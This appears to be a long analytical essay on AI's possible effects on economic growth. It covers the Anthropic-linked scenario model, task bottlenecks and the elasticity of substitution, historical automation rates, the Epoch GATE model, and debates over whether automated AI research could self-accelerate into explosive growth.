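The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is the average share of working time spent on tasks for which people often use Claude at work. Uses in which Claude only assists count half. The figure is conservative in that it counts tasks for which Claude is rarely used as zero, but Claude users may not be typical of all AI users.

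The 10 percent figure is partly a judgement. In a Census Bureau survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms that have adopted AI use it for only a few tasks, and not every time those tasks come up.

The saving per task is an assumption even for 2026, when it ranges from 0.30 in the modest scenario to 0.45 in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues based these values on trials and the experience of leading firms. A study of conversations with Claude had estimated a saving of 1.6, about four times as large, but they did not use that estimate. Even in their extreme scenario, the saving reaches only half of it.

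To reach the 2030 values from 1.4 percent, the share of work done with AI has to grow about 35 percent a year in the modest scenario and 85 percent a year in the substantial one. In the extreme scenario, it has to multiply by 2.4 every year for three and a half years. For the share of tasks affected, Korinek and colleagues used values near the bottom, middle and top of the range in Eloundou's ratings. The data up to 2026 don't show which of the three paths AI use will follow, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads.

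Korinek and his co-author Peter McCrory are both economists at Anthropic, where Korinek is head of transformative AI economic studies. Anthropic sells the technology whose effects they model and supplied some of the usage data. The paper carries a note that the views are the authors' own. Their choices do not consistently lean towards high growth; they rejected the figure of 1.6, for example. They publish every equation and input, so anyone who distrusts a number can replace it.

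### Changing one input at a time

The formula gives a TFP gain 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The share of tasks affected is 2.5 times as high, the share done with AI is 3 times as high and the saving is 2.7 times as high, and the formula multiplies these together.

Starting from the extreme scenario, one can set each input in turn to its value in the substantial scenario:

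| Change to the extreme scenario | Calculation | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 | 0.144 |
| Firms use AI for 40% of affected work, not 60% | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.80 | 0.096 |
| AI affects 30% of tasks, not 50% | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.80 | 0.086 |
| The log saving is 0.45, not 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.081 |

The saving per task matters slightly more than the other inputs. The extreme scenario's gain holds up fairly well if only one input falls short. It shrinks by between a third and 44 percent, but is still at least two and a half times the substantial scenario's 0.032. If two inputs fall short together, the gain does not hold up well and drops to between 0.049 and 0.058.

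How likely that is depends on whether the inputs move together. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of reaching its extreme value, all three would do so in one case in 27, compared with one in three if they always rose and fell together. Better AI probably raises all of them, since it can do more tasks, saves more on each and gives firms more reason to adopt it. But firms tend to start with the tasks where AI saves the most, so the average saving could fall as use spreads.

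Different inputs can also lead to similar GDP gains. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median respondent expected AI to affect more tasks than in the substantial scenario (44 percent against 30) but to do less of the work on its own. The median GDP gain was 8.6 percent, close to the scenario's 8.3 percent.

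This is weak support for that scenario, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When cognitive workers were given a list of eight tasks, their answers implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same group gave a median of 27 percent. With the lower figure and the public's median answers to the other questions, the formula gives a TFP gain of 1.8 percent instead of 4.6 percent.

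Growth also doesn't stay at 15.4 percent in the model. The share of tasks affected and the share done with AI both follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises from about 17 percent at the start of 2029 to 30 percent a year later. About half of the total TFP gain since 2024 occurs in that year.

The curves also have an upper limit. If AI affected all cognitive work and firms used it every time, with the saving still at 0.80, the formula would give 0.6 × 0.624 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.30, about twice the gain in 2030. After that, growth from this source would stop unless the saving per task kept rising. The model ends in 2030 and is no basis for expecting growth to stay at 15.4 percent.

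### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

TFP excludes growth from extra capital, but in the model firms also respond to AI by buying more computers, software and buildings. By 2030 the capital stock in the substantial scenario is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. Since capital receives a little over 40 percent of income by then, this adds about 5.5 percent to GDP. Adding the 3.1 percent from TFP gives about 8.5 percent, which slightly higher unemployment reduces to 8.3 percent.

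Firms need more capital because a more productive economy uses more equipment of every kind, and because automation moves tasks from people to machines. When software takes over processing an insurance claim, the firm needs computing power in place of an employee's time, and the employee can do other work, so the economy has the output of both.

The TFP formula treats automation and augmentation the same, because only the fall in cost matters for productivity, but the distinction makes a large difference to GDP. If all AI use in the substantial scenario helped workers instead of replacing them, TFP would still rise by about 3 percent. But by the paper's approximate equations, GDP would rise by only about 5 percent instead of 9. (The full simulation, which also includes unemployment, gives the published figure of 8.3 percent instead of 9.) More than a third of the extra GDP therefore comes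 from the assumptions that AI mostly works alone and that investors will supply the necessary capital without a steep rise in its price.

For the same reason, the scenarios' GDP gains are not comparable with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. The MIT Stone Center calculates that the three scenarios add an average of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points to annual TFP growth up to 2030. On this measure, the modest scenario's annual gain is nearly twice Acemoglu's, while the substantial scenario's is somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's.

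### What the model leaves out

Some of the omissions make growth look too low. AI has no effect on physical work in the model, so there are no robots like those that fill the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. Korinek and colleagues give this as the main reason for stopping at 2030. They also set the saving per task by hand, so discoveries made with AI never improve AI or extend automation to new tasks. Research adds well under 1 percent to output in all three scenarios. Any acceleration from AI improving itself must already be included in the assumed savings, so the model cannot show whether it would happen.

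Other omissions make growth look too high. Brown mentions political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. The model also has no recessions or financial crises. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that it calculates GDP entirely from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs normally spend less, which causes other people to lose their jobs too. Leaving this out matters little in the modest scenario, where unemployment barely changes. In the extreme scenario, which has the fastest growth, nearly 12 percent of workers are unemployed by 2030, so the missing fall in spending could be largest there.

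## Tasks that resist automation and how far they hold growth back

Some economists expect AI to improve very quickly but growth to rise slowly, mainly because of weak links, the tasks that machines cannot yet do. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of human work by 2030 and people do the rest.

### Why spending moves to whatever stays scarce

The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory. The name refers to the rubber seals that, as Conversable Economist recounts, became brittle in the cold and caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, which better engines would not have prevented.

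Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea of Baumol's cost disease to AI in 2017. If tasks complement each other (an elasticity of substitution below one), the money people save on cheaper tasks goes to tasks that machines cannot do. The Foundation for American Innovation notes, for example, that televisions have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets.

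The share of national income that goes to the owners of machines rises as machines take over more tasks, and falls as the tasks they already do get cheaper. Aghion and his co-authors showed that these two effects can cancel out. An economy could then automate nearly all of its tasks and still grow at a steady rate, with workers keeping a large part of the income.

Something similar can happen within a single job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. Jones says this is because radiologists do more than read scans.

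### The ceiling on output

A simple example shows how much an economy gains if some of its tasks become free. Suppose that people do all the tasks, all tasks are equally important, and each gets one unit of labour and produces one unit. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the task quantities, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals. Output starts at 1.

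Now suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of half the tasks. One divided by an unlimited quantity is zero, so each of those tasks counts as zero in the average. The workers who did them move to the other half, where each task now gets two units of labour and counts as 1/2. The average is half of 0 plus half of 1/2, or 1/4, so output is 4, four times its original level. Further improvements in the automated tasks cannot raise it.

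For any share s of tasks that become free, and any elasticity below one, the same steps give:

output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity (σ) | 5% of tasks free | 20% free | 50% free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.05 times | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 1.75 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.67 | 9.3 | 1,024 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is near zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, so automating a task helps only by freeing workers for other work. As long as σ is below one, people spend a smaller share of their money on a task each time its price falls, and the total gain is finite. That limit rises as σ approaches one and disappears at one, where the share stays constant and every halving of the price makes people richer by the same percentage.

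This caps the level of output, but growth can still be fast until output reaches the cap. An economy that quadruples in ten years, for example, grows 15 percent a year.

### Whether workers can move

A common version of the argument puts a much lower ceiling on the GDP gains from automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, at no cost, GDP would rise by only about 18 percent with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. If only software, at 2 percent of GDP, became free, GDP would rise by 2 percent or less unless σ were above 0.5.

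These calculations keep the amount of work on all other tasks the same, so the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ) instead of −1/(1 − σ). In effect, the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and be fully productive there, the gain would be 78 percent instead of 18 percent.

Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from Jones's journal article, where replacing all cognitive labour, put at 50 percent of inputs, raises GDP by 19 percent. That matches the formula at an elasticity of 0.2 if workers don't change jobs. If they do, output would more than double. The low figures make sense for the first few years, since an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician. But Conversable Economist expects the change to take a few decades. In that time most workers would find other work or retire, and new workers would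 train for different jobs, so 19 percent looks too low.

### Evidence on the elasticity

No study measures σ across all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which are nearly always below one. They cite an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 from a paper by Alwyn Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from one by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. They treat these numbers as upper limits for σ because firms can also give machines more tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves.

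Computers provide a second kind of evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. An elasticity below one would produce such a fall. But the share had risen from 3.7 percent in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, so something else, perhaps new uses for computers, must matter too.

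An elasticity below one is therefore well supported for the past. But the estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices, and nobody has observed an economy in which half of all tasks became almost free. The exact elasticity also matters less than the share of tasks that become free. With half of all tasks free, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the ceiling from 2.7 to 5.7 times. If σ stays at 0.3 and the share of free tasks rises from 50 to 95 percent, the ceiling rises from 2.7 to 72 times.

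### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, OpenAI's AI research tool, to estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks. It listed essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

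Jones and Tonetti combine this with national accounts and conclude that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If firms had kept buying better machines but used them only for tasks that machines already did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then. So better machines contributed to growth mainly because firms kept using them for new tasks.

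The AI tool's estimates are the weakest part of this analysis. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated speed, the gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

They then simulate the future with a model in which higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In one version, machines keep improving at their past rate. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in this version becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model has broken down.

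The US economy has not sustained growth of 4.2 percent since 2020, so the dates in the fast version are already too early. The results also change between drafts. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, incomes in 2060 were 19 percent above the path of constant growth. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast version reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10 percent. In every draft, though, growth accelerates slowly if automation continues at its historical pace.

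### GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model also has an elasticity below one, but it produces much faster growth. In the model, investors buy AI chips and pay for research into better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and runs the AI workers that do them. The extra output pays for further investment.

Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027. Growth can pass 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, but growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent. The default setting for substitution between tasks corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61. Making the bottlenecks much tighter usually did not prevent a large acceleration in the first five years.

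GATE's fast growth is consistent with the ceiling on output. If 30 percent of tasks became free at a σ of 0.61, output could rise to about 2.5 times its starting level. An economy that got there in five years would grow 20 percent a year. Growth in GATE is so fast because the model automates a large share of tasks within a few years and supplies a vast number of AI workers to do them.

Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, who described the results for Epoch AI in June 2025, consider the 23 percent forecast extremely unlikely to come true. By Korinek and colleagues' estimate, AI took part in only about 1.4 percent of US work in mid-2026, so their doubt looks justified. The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of its output. Epoch AI offers three optional additions that make the results less extreme:

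- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors don't know how far automation can go. They see a 50 percent chance that AI will never do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI cannot move to other tasks.

The third addition corresponds to the lower of the two ceilings. For 30 percent of tasks, it reduces the maximum from 2.5 to 1.7 times the starting level. With all three additions included, the world economy still grows 12 percent a year once AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth becomes explosive around full automation.

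These tests change how much people invest and whether workers can move. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the tests do not model how long firms take to adopt AI, or the robots that physical tasks require. They also point out that GATE omits growth in total factor productivity, and that including it would make the projected growth even faster. GATE's results are good evidence that an elasticity below one does not by itself rule out fast growth, but they provide little evidence about when such growth could start.

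### What fast growth requires

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce energy and slow automation, and find none decisive. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not, but they warn against high confidence in that estimate.

Their central argument is that an economy can use its savings to build AI workers, which it cannot do with people. In one of their models, technology does not improve and the economy invests in AI workers and ordinary machines. They calculate that hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000, based on chip prices and an estimate of how much computation a brain does. At that price, output grows more than 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its income, a savings rate that Western countries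 have reached before.

But the AI worker in this model can do everything a human worker does, so no weak links remain. The calculation shows what would follow if an economy reached full automation, but not whether one will. Erdil and Besiroglu also complain that sceptics rarely calculate how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. Jones and Tonetti did so in simulations published three years later.

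Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, take bottlenecks into account and find that growth can still become explosive if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The ceiling formula shows how fast that is. Each time machines take over more of the remaining human tasks, the ceiling rises, and an economy can keep growing as long as this continues. The table assumes a σ of 0.3, workers who can move, and a steady labour share:

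| Growth in output per person | Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Today's human tasks that machines do after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 15% | 9% | 62% |
| 30% | 17% | 84% |

The first row is close to what Jones and Tonetti found for the past. Explosive growth would require automating tasks ten times as fast. Even in the computer industry, machines took over only about 4 percent of the remaining tasks a year.

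Korinek and colleagues count 62 percent of US workers in cognitive occupations. If AI could do all of this work at no cost within ten years, and the workers all found equally productive physical jobs, growth could average about 15 percent a year over the decade. It would then slow sharply unless machines also took over physical work. Growth of 30 percent a year for a decade would require robots to do physical work from the start.

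### The last tasks

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades, such as looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. They simulate three possibilities for the last tasks left to people. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always have to do a small share, growth finally falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the third case, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the outcome depends on how strongly automation speeds up research.

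If machines improve at their past rate, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. A forecast for the 2030s therefore depends on how quickly machines take over the large amount of ordinary work, not on whether they ever do the last few tasks. Even if 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever, the ceiling on output at a σ of 0.3 would be 72 times today's level, which would allow 15 percent annual growth for about 30 years.

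In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor accepts their model but expects different dates. Bayesian Investor thinks robots will match a typical human at general physical work by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

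That is a fair criticism of the data, but the post has little evidence for its own dates. It relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which mainly concern software, and asserts that the trend will extend to physical work. It also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits growth. But if energy or land became the scarce input instead, how easily other inputs could replace it would matter just as much.

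At the other extreme, Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that a physical task needs ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects. If computing capacity grows 22 percent a year, AI can take over the cognitive work in Bara's example after about 12 years and the physical work after 92. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If computing capacity doubled every year, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23.

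People who expect slow growth have to assume that physical work and personal care will remain hard to automate for decades, and that the economy cannot easily do without them. Explosive growth in the 2030s requires cheap, numerous general-purpose robots within a few years. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason to expect delays, because more than 20 years have passed since driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

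## Whether automated research speeds up the whole economy

Forecasts that robots are decades away assume that people will keep inventing things at roughly the usual pace. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster before the economy changes much. The resulting superintelligence then directs the building of robots and factories. This could only happen if AI research can accelerate itself and the acceleration then spreads to fields that depend on laboratories, patients and building sites.

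### How research turns into growth

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed what economists now call semi-endogenous growth theory. It treats new ideas as something that an economy produces from research. Its central equation, the idea production function, is:

growth rate of ideas = constant × (research input)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

The stock of ideas is the level of technology. The exponent λ is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is above zero and research input stays constant, growth slows, so steady growth needs ever more research.

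Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues use 1/2.86, or about 0.35. They base this on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors.

Returns of 0.35 fit the long record of steady growth. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). With returns of 0.35, 100 times as much research multiplies the stock of ideas by 100^0.35, or about five. Over 70 years, that is growth of 2.3 percent a year, close to the actual growth of US income per person. This match is not independent evidence for the 0.35 figure, because Bloom and his co-authors estimated the returns from the same kind of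 history.

If AI permanently raised research input in every field to ten times its normal level, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10^0.35, or about 2.2 times, what it would otherwise have been. If ideas normally grow 1 percent a year and researchers never duplicate each other's work, the stock would be about 50 percent above its old path after ten years and 90 percent after thirty. If some work is duplicated, with λ at 0.5, the gain after ten years would be only 19 percent.

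A tenfold increase in research would therefore add about 2 to 4 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. That would be an enormous change for a rich country. The economy would stay larger afterward, but the extra growth would fade as ideas get harder to find unless research input kept multiplying.

### Why AI software could be different

A better cancer drug does not produce more cancer researchers. A better AI algorithm can, in effect, produce more AI researchers, because it lets the same chips run more copies of an AI system that does research. If AI did all AI research, research input would grow in proportion to the quality of the software, and the equation would become:

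growth rate of software quality = constant × (software quality)^(λ − β)

When λ is larger than β, returns are above one and each improvement speeds up the next. With returns of 1.5, for example, doubling cumulative research effort makes the software 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, more than enough for the next doubling of effort. With returns of 0.35, the software becomes only 1.27 times as efficient, and progress slows.

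*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates these returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the paper's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed the research, fully automated AI research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

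Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting published papers in each field. They measured output by how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell. If this year's software needs a third of the computing power that last year's did for the same performance, its quality has tripled by this measure.

Both measures are rough. A count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that heavily inspired residual connections, a technique language models use. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. Plausible values for the returns range from below one to above it.

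They also tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. In continuously compounded rates, the company's computing power grew 1.3 a year (3.7 times), its staff 0.85 (2.3 times) and the efficiency of language models 1.1 (3 times). Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of about two-thirds because that is roughly its share of research spending. Dividing output growth by input growth gives:

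1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This method puts the returns just below one, and small errors in any of the inputs could push the estimate above one. Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI also builds on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth of research inputs and raise the estimated returns.

### Experiments need computing power

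AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests use a lot of chips. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the new researchers may have to wait for experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power has a weight of two-thirds and does not grow, the effective returns fall to a third of the original estimates, from a range of 1.2 to 1.9 to a range of 0.4 to 0.6. That is too low for software research to accelerate itself.

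That correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between computing power and researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper over that period while wages rose. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, computing power and researchers are good substitutes.

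Their first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means that clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. They then changed the input to the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, because experiments may have to grow along with AI models to be informative about the newest one. The cost of each such experiment has risen faster than wages, and with this change the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

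The question remains open. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct data on how much computing each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

Even an elasticity somewhat below one would allow a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 12 days. Chip shortages would eventually stop the acceleration, but perhaps only after several years' worth of advances.

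Another weakness of the standard equation is its implication that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, even after the number has grown a millionfold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because there are only so many useful research tasks to do at once. The essay still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion.

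### Models of the loop from 2026

Several papers from 2026 try to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It calculates that AI progress would accelerate without more chips or people if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. AI companies' reports of how much their engineers have sped up suggest the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents came out. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, although it appeared to be getting stronger.

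The 9 percent is a rough calculation from companies' reports about their own staff, and the amount of work that AI does in these companies is changing quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic says that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether more AI researchers can always replace better ones. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore distinguishes capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (how much work it does on each chip). Research stalls on the tasks AI cannot do if only efficiency improves, while a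 company that improves only capability has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

Self-acceleration in this model requires returns above one for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The software loop took off in 49 percent of simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so 49 percent is probably too high as an overall probability.

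The time each round of improvement takes could also slow the loop. A company has to train a new model before the model can help design its successor, and training can take three months or more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that output can approach infinity at a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity, only if this time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity. For example, if the growth rate doubled every year, output would still be finite on every date.

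*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration and rising difficulty can later end it. In its model, companies that share improvements can accelerate together even if none could alone. Estimates for a single company may therefore leave out part of the feedback loop.

On this evidence, AI software could plausibly enter a period of self-acceleration in the next few years, and this is a serious possibility, but confident forecasts in either direction are hard to justify. The returns are close to the threshold for self-acceleration, and the data that would settle the question, such as how companies divide their chips between running experiments and running AI researchers, are mostly private.

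### From algorithms to medicine and construction

The returns of 1.2 to 1.9 are for software, where a researcher can change a program, run it and see the result the same day. Scenarios often assume that faster AI research will also speed up progress in everything else. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold the field back.

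Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for designing the molecule and seven for testing it on animals and people. If AI made the design instant, the drug would arrive after seven years, only 1.4 times as fast. AI could also design many more molecules, and ones that fail less often. But testing them would take more laboratories, doctors and volunteers, which better algorithms don't provide. Similarly, in energy and construction, a better design adds to output only after someone has built it.

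Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, take an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they concede that even AI that generally surpasses people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. They also expect AI to learn more slowly in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow, noisy or expensive.

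Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities because AI systems could get much better at improving algorithms without getting as much better at other valuable work. Software research would then accelerate while most of the economy changed little.

As a rough calculation, suppose AI did half of the research tasks in every field at no cost, and the researchers moved to the other half. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, the weak-link formula gives four times as much effective research. At returns of 0.35, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 60 percent above its old path. If researchers never duplicated work, it would be about 22 percent above that path after ten years, adding roughly 2 points a year to growth. That is about the usual growth rate of US income per person, but far from explosive. The calculation also assumes that AI takes over laboratory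 work as readily as programming.

### Why the Anthropic Institute model finds so little

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32 percent by 2030 but raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent. In the model, the share of GDP spent on research is the same with or without AI, so AI raises research input only as much as it raises GDP. A 32 percent increase in research speeds up the growth of ideas by at most the same proportion, from 1 percent a year to 1.32 percent. Most of AI's effect on GDP comes after 2027, which leaves little time for the faster growth to add up. If research input stayed 32 percent higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger than without AI.

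In effect, the model gives AI no special advantage in research over other kinds of work. Physical tasks hold back research just as they do the rest of the economy. The savings assumed for each task already include any gains from AI improving itself, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

If research input had jumped to four times its normal level at the start of 2028, the stock of ideas would be about 5.5 percent above its old path two years later, under the same equation. That is nine times the model's result, but still only a sixth of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario. Before 2030, then, most of AI's contribution to growth would have to come from doing existing work more cheaply. The 0.6 percent figure is a poor guide to the 2030s, when a larger research effort would have had time to produce results.

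### When several loops add up

Davidson and colleagues use the same theory of ideas but reach a far more dramatic conclusion. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, and their conclusions differ because of what the models include. Davidson and colleagues divide research into several fields, and progress in one field helps the others. Better software and better chips both let the economy run more AI workers, which can do research in either field or produce goods. The extra output then pays for more chips and research.

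Growth becomes explosive when these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that this depends on the labour share, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does in each part of the economy. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, a share of 8 percent doubles the long-run growth rate, and 13 percent is enough to make growth explosive.

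A simplified version of their condition shows why the threshold is so low. Suppose the number of AI workers doubles. If AI does 10 percent of the work of producing goods, output rises by about a tenth of a doubling once investment has caught up, and the economy can spend the extra output on more AI workers. This loop has a weight of 1. For the research loops, the weights are the returns to research: 0.35 for research in general, 1.2 for AI software and, as an illustrative value, 5 for chips, where ideas have become harder to find much more slowly than elsewhere. Multiplying each weight by the share of tasks that AI does gives the strength of each loop:

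| Where AI does the work | Weight | AI does 13% of tasks everywhere | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Research in general | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| AI software research | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Total | 7.55 | about 1 | 1.52 |

A total above one means that each doubling of AI workers leads to more than one further doubling. The total reaches one when AI does about 13 percent of tasks, and two-thirds of that total comes from chip research. If AI could not help with chip research, the threshold would be 39 percent. The 13 percent threshold therefore depends on chips continuing to improve as readily as in the past, in an industry that needs expensive factories that take years to build.

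The last column matches a simulation by Davidson and colleagues in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere. Output becomes infinite within six years, which means the model must stop applying before then. In the simplified version, this result requires software returns of at least about 0.7. The uncorrected estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 exceed that threshold, but the estimates that allow for the cost of experiments are only 0.4 to 0.6. The unresolved question about computing power could therefore determine whether the model predicts runaway growth across the whole economy.

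The thresholds also assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks, so tasks that only people can do never hold output back. With a lower elasticity, growth eventually slows unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues note that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the explosive phase.

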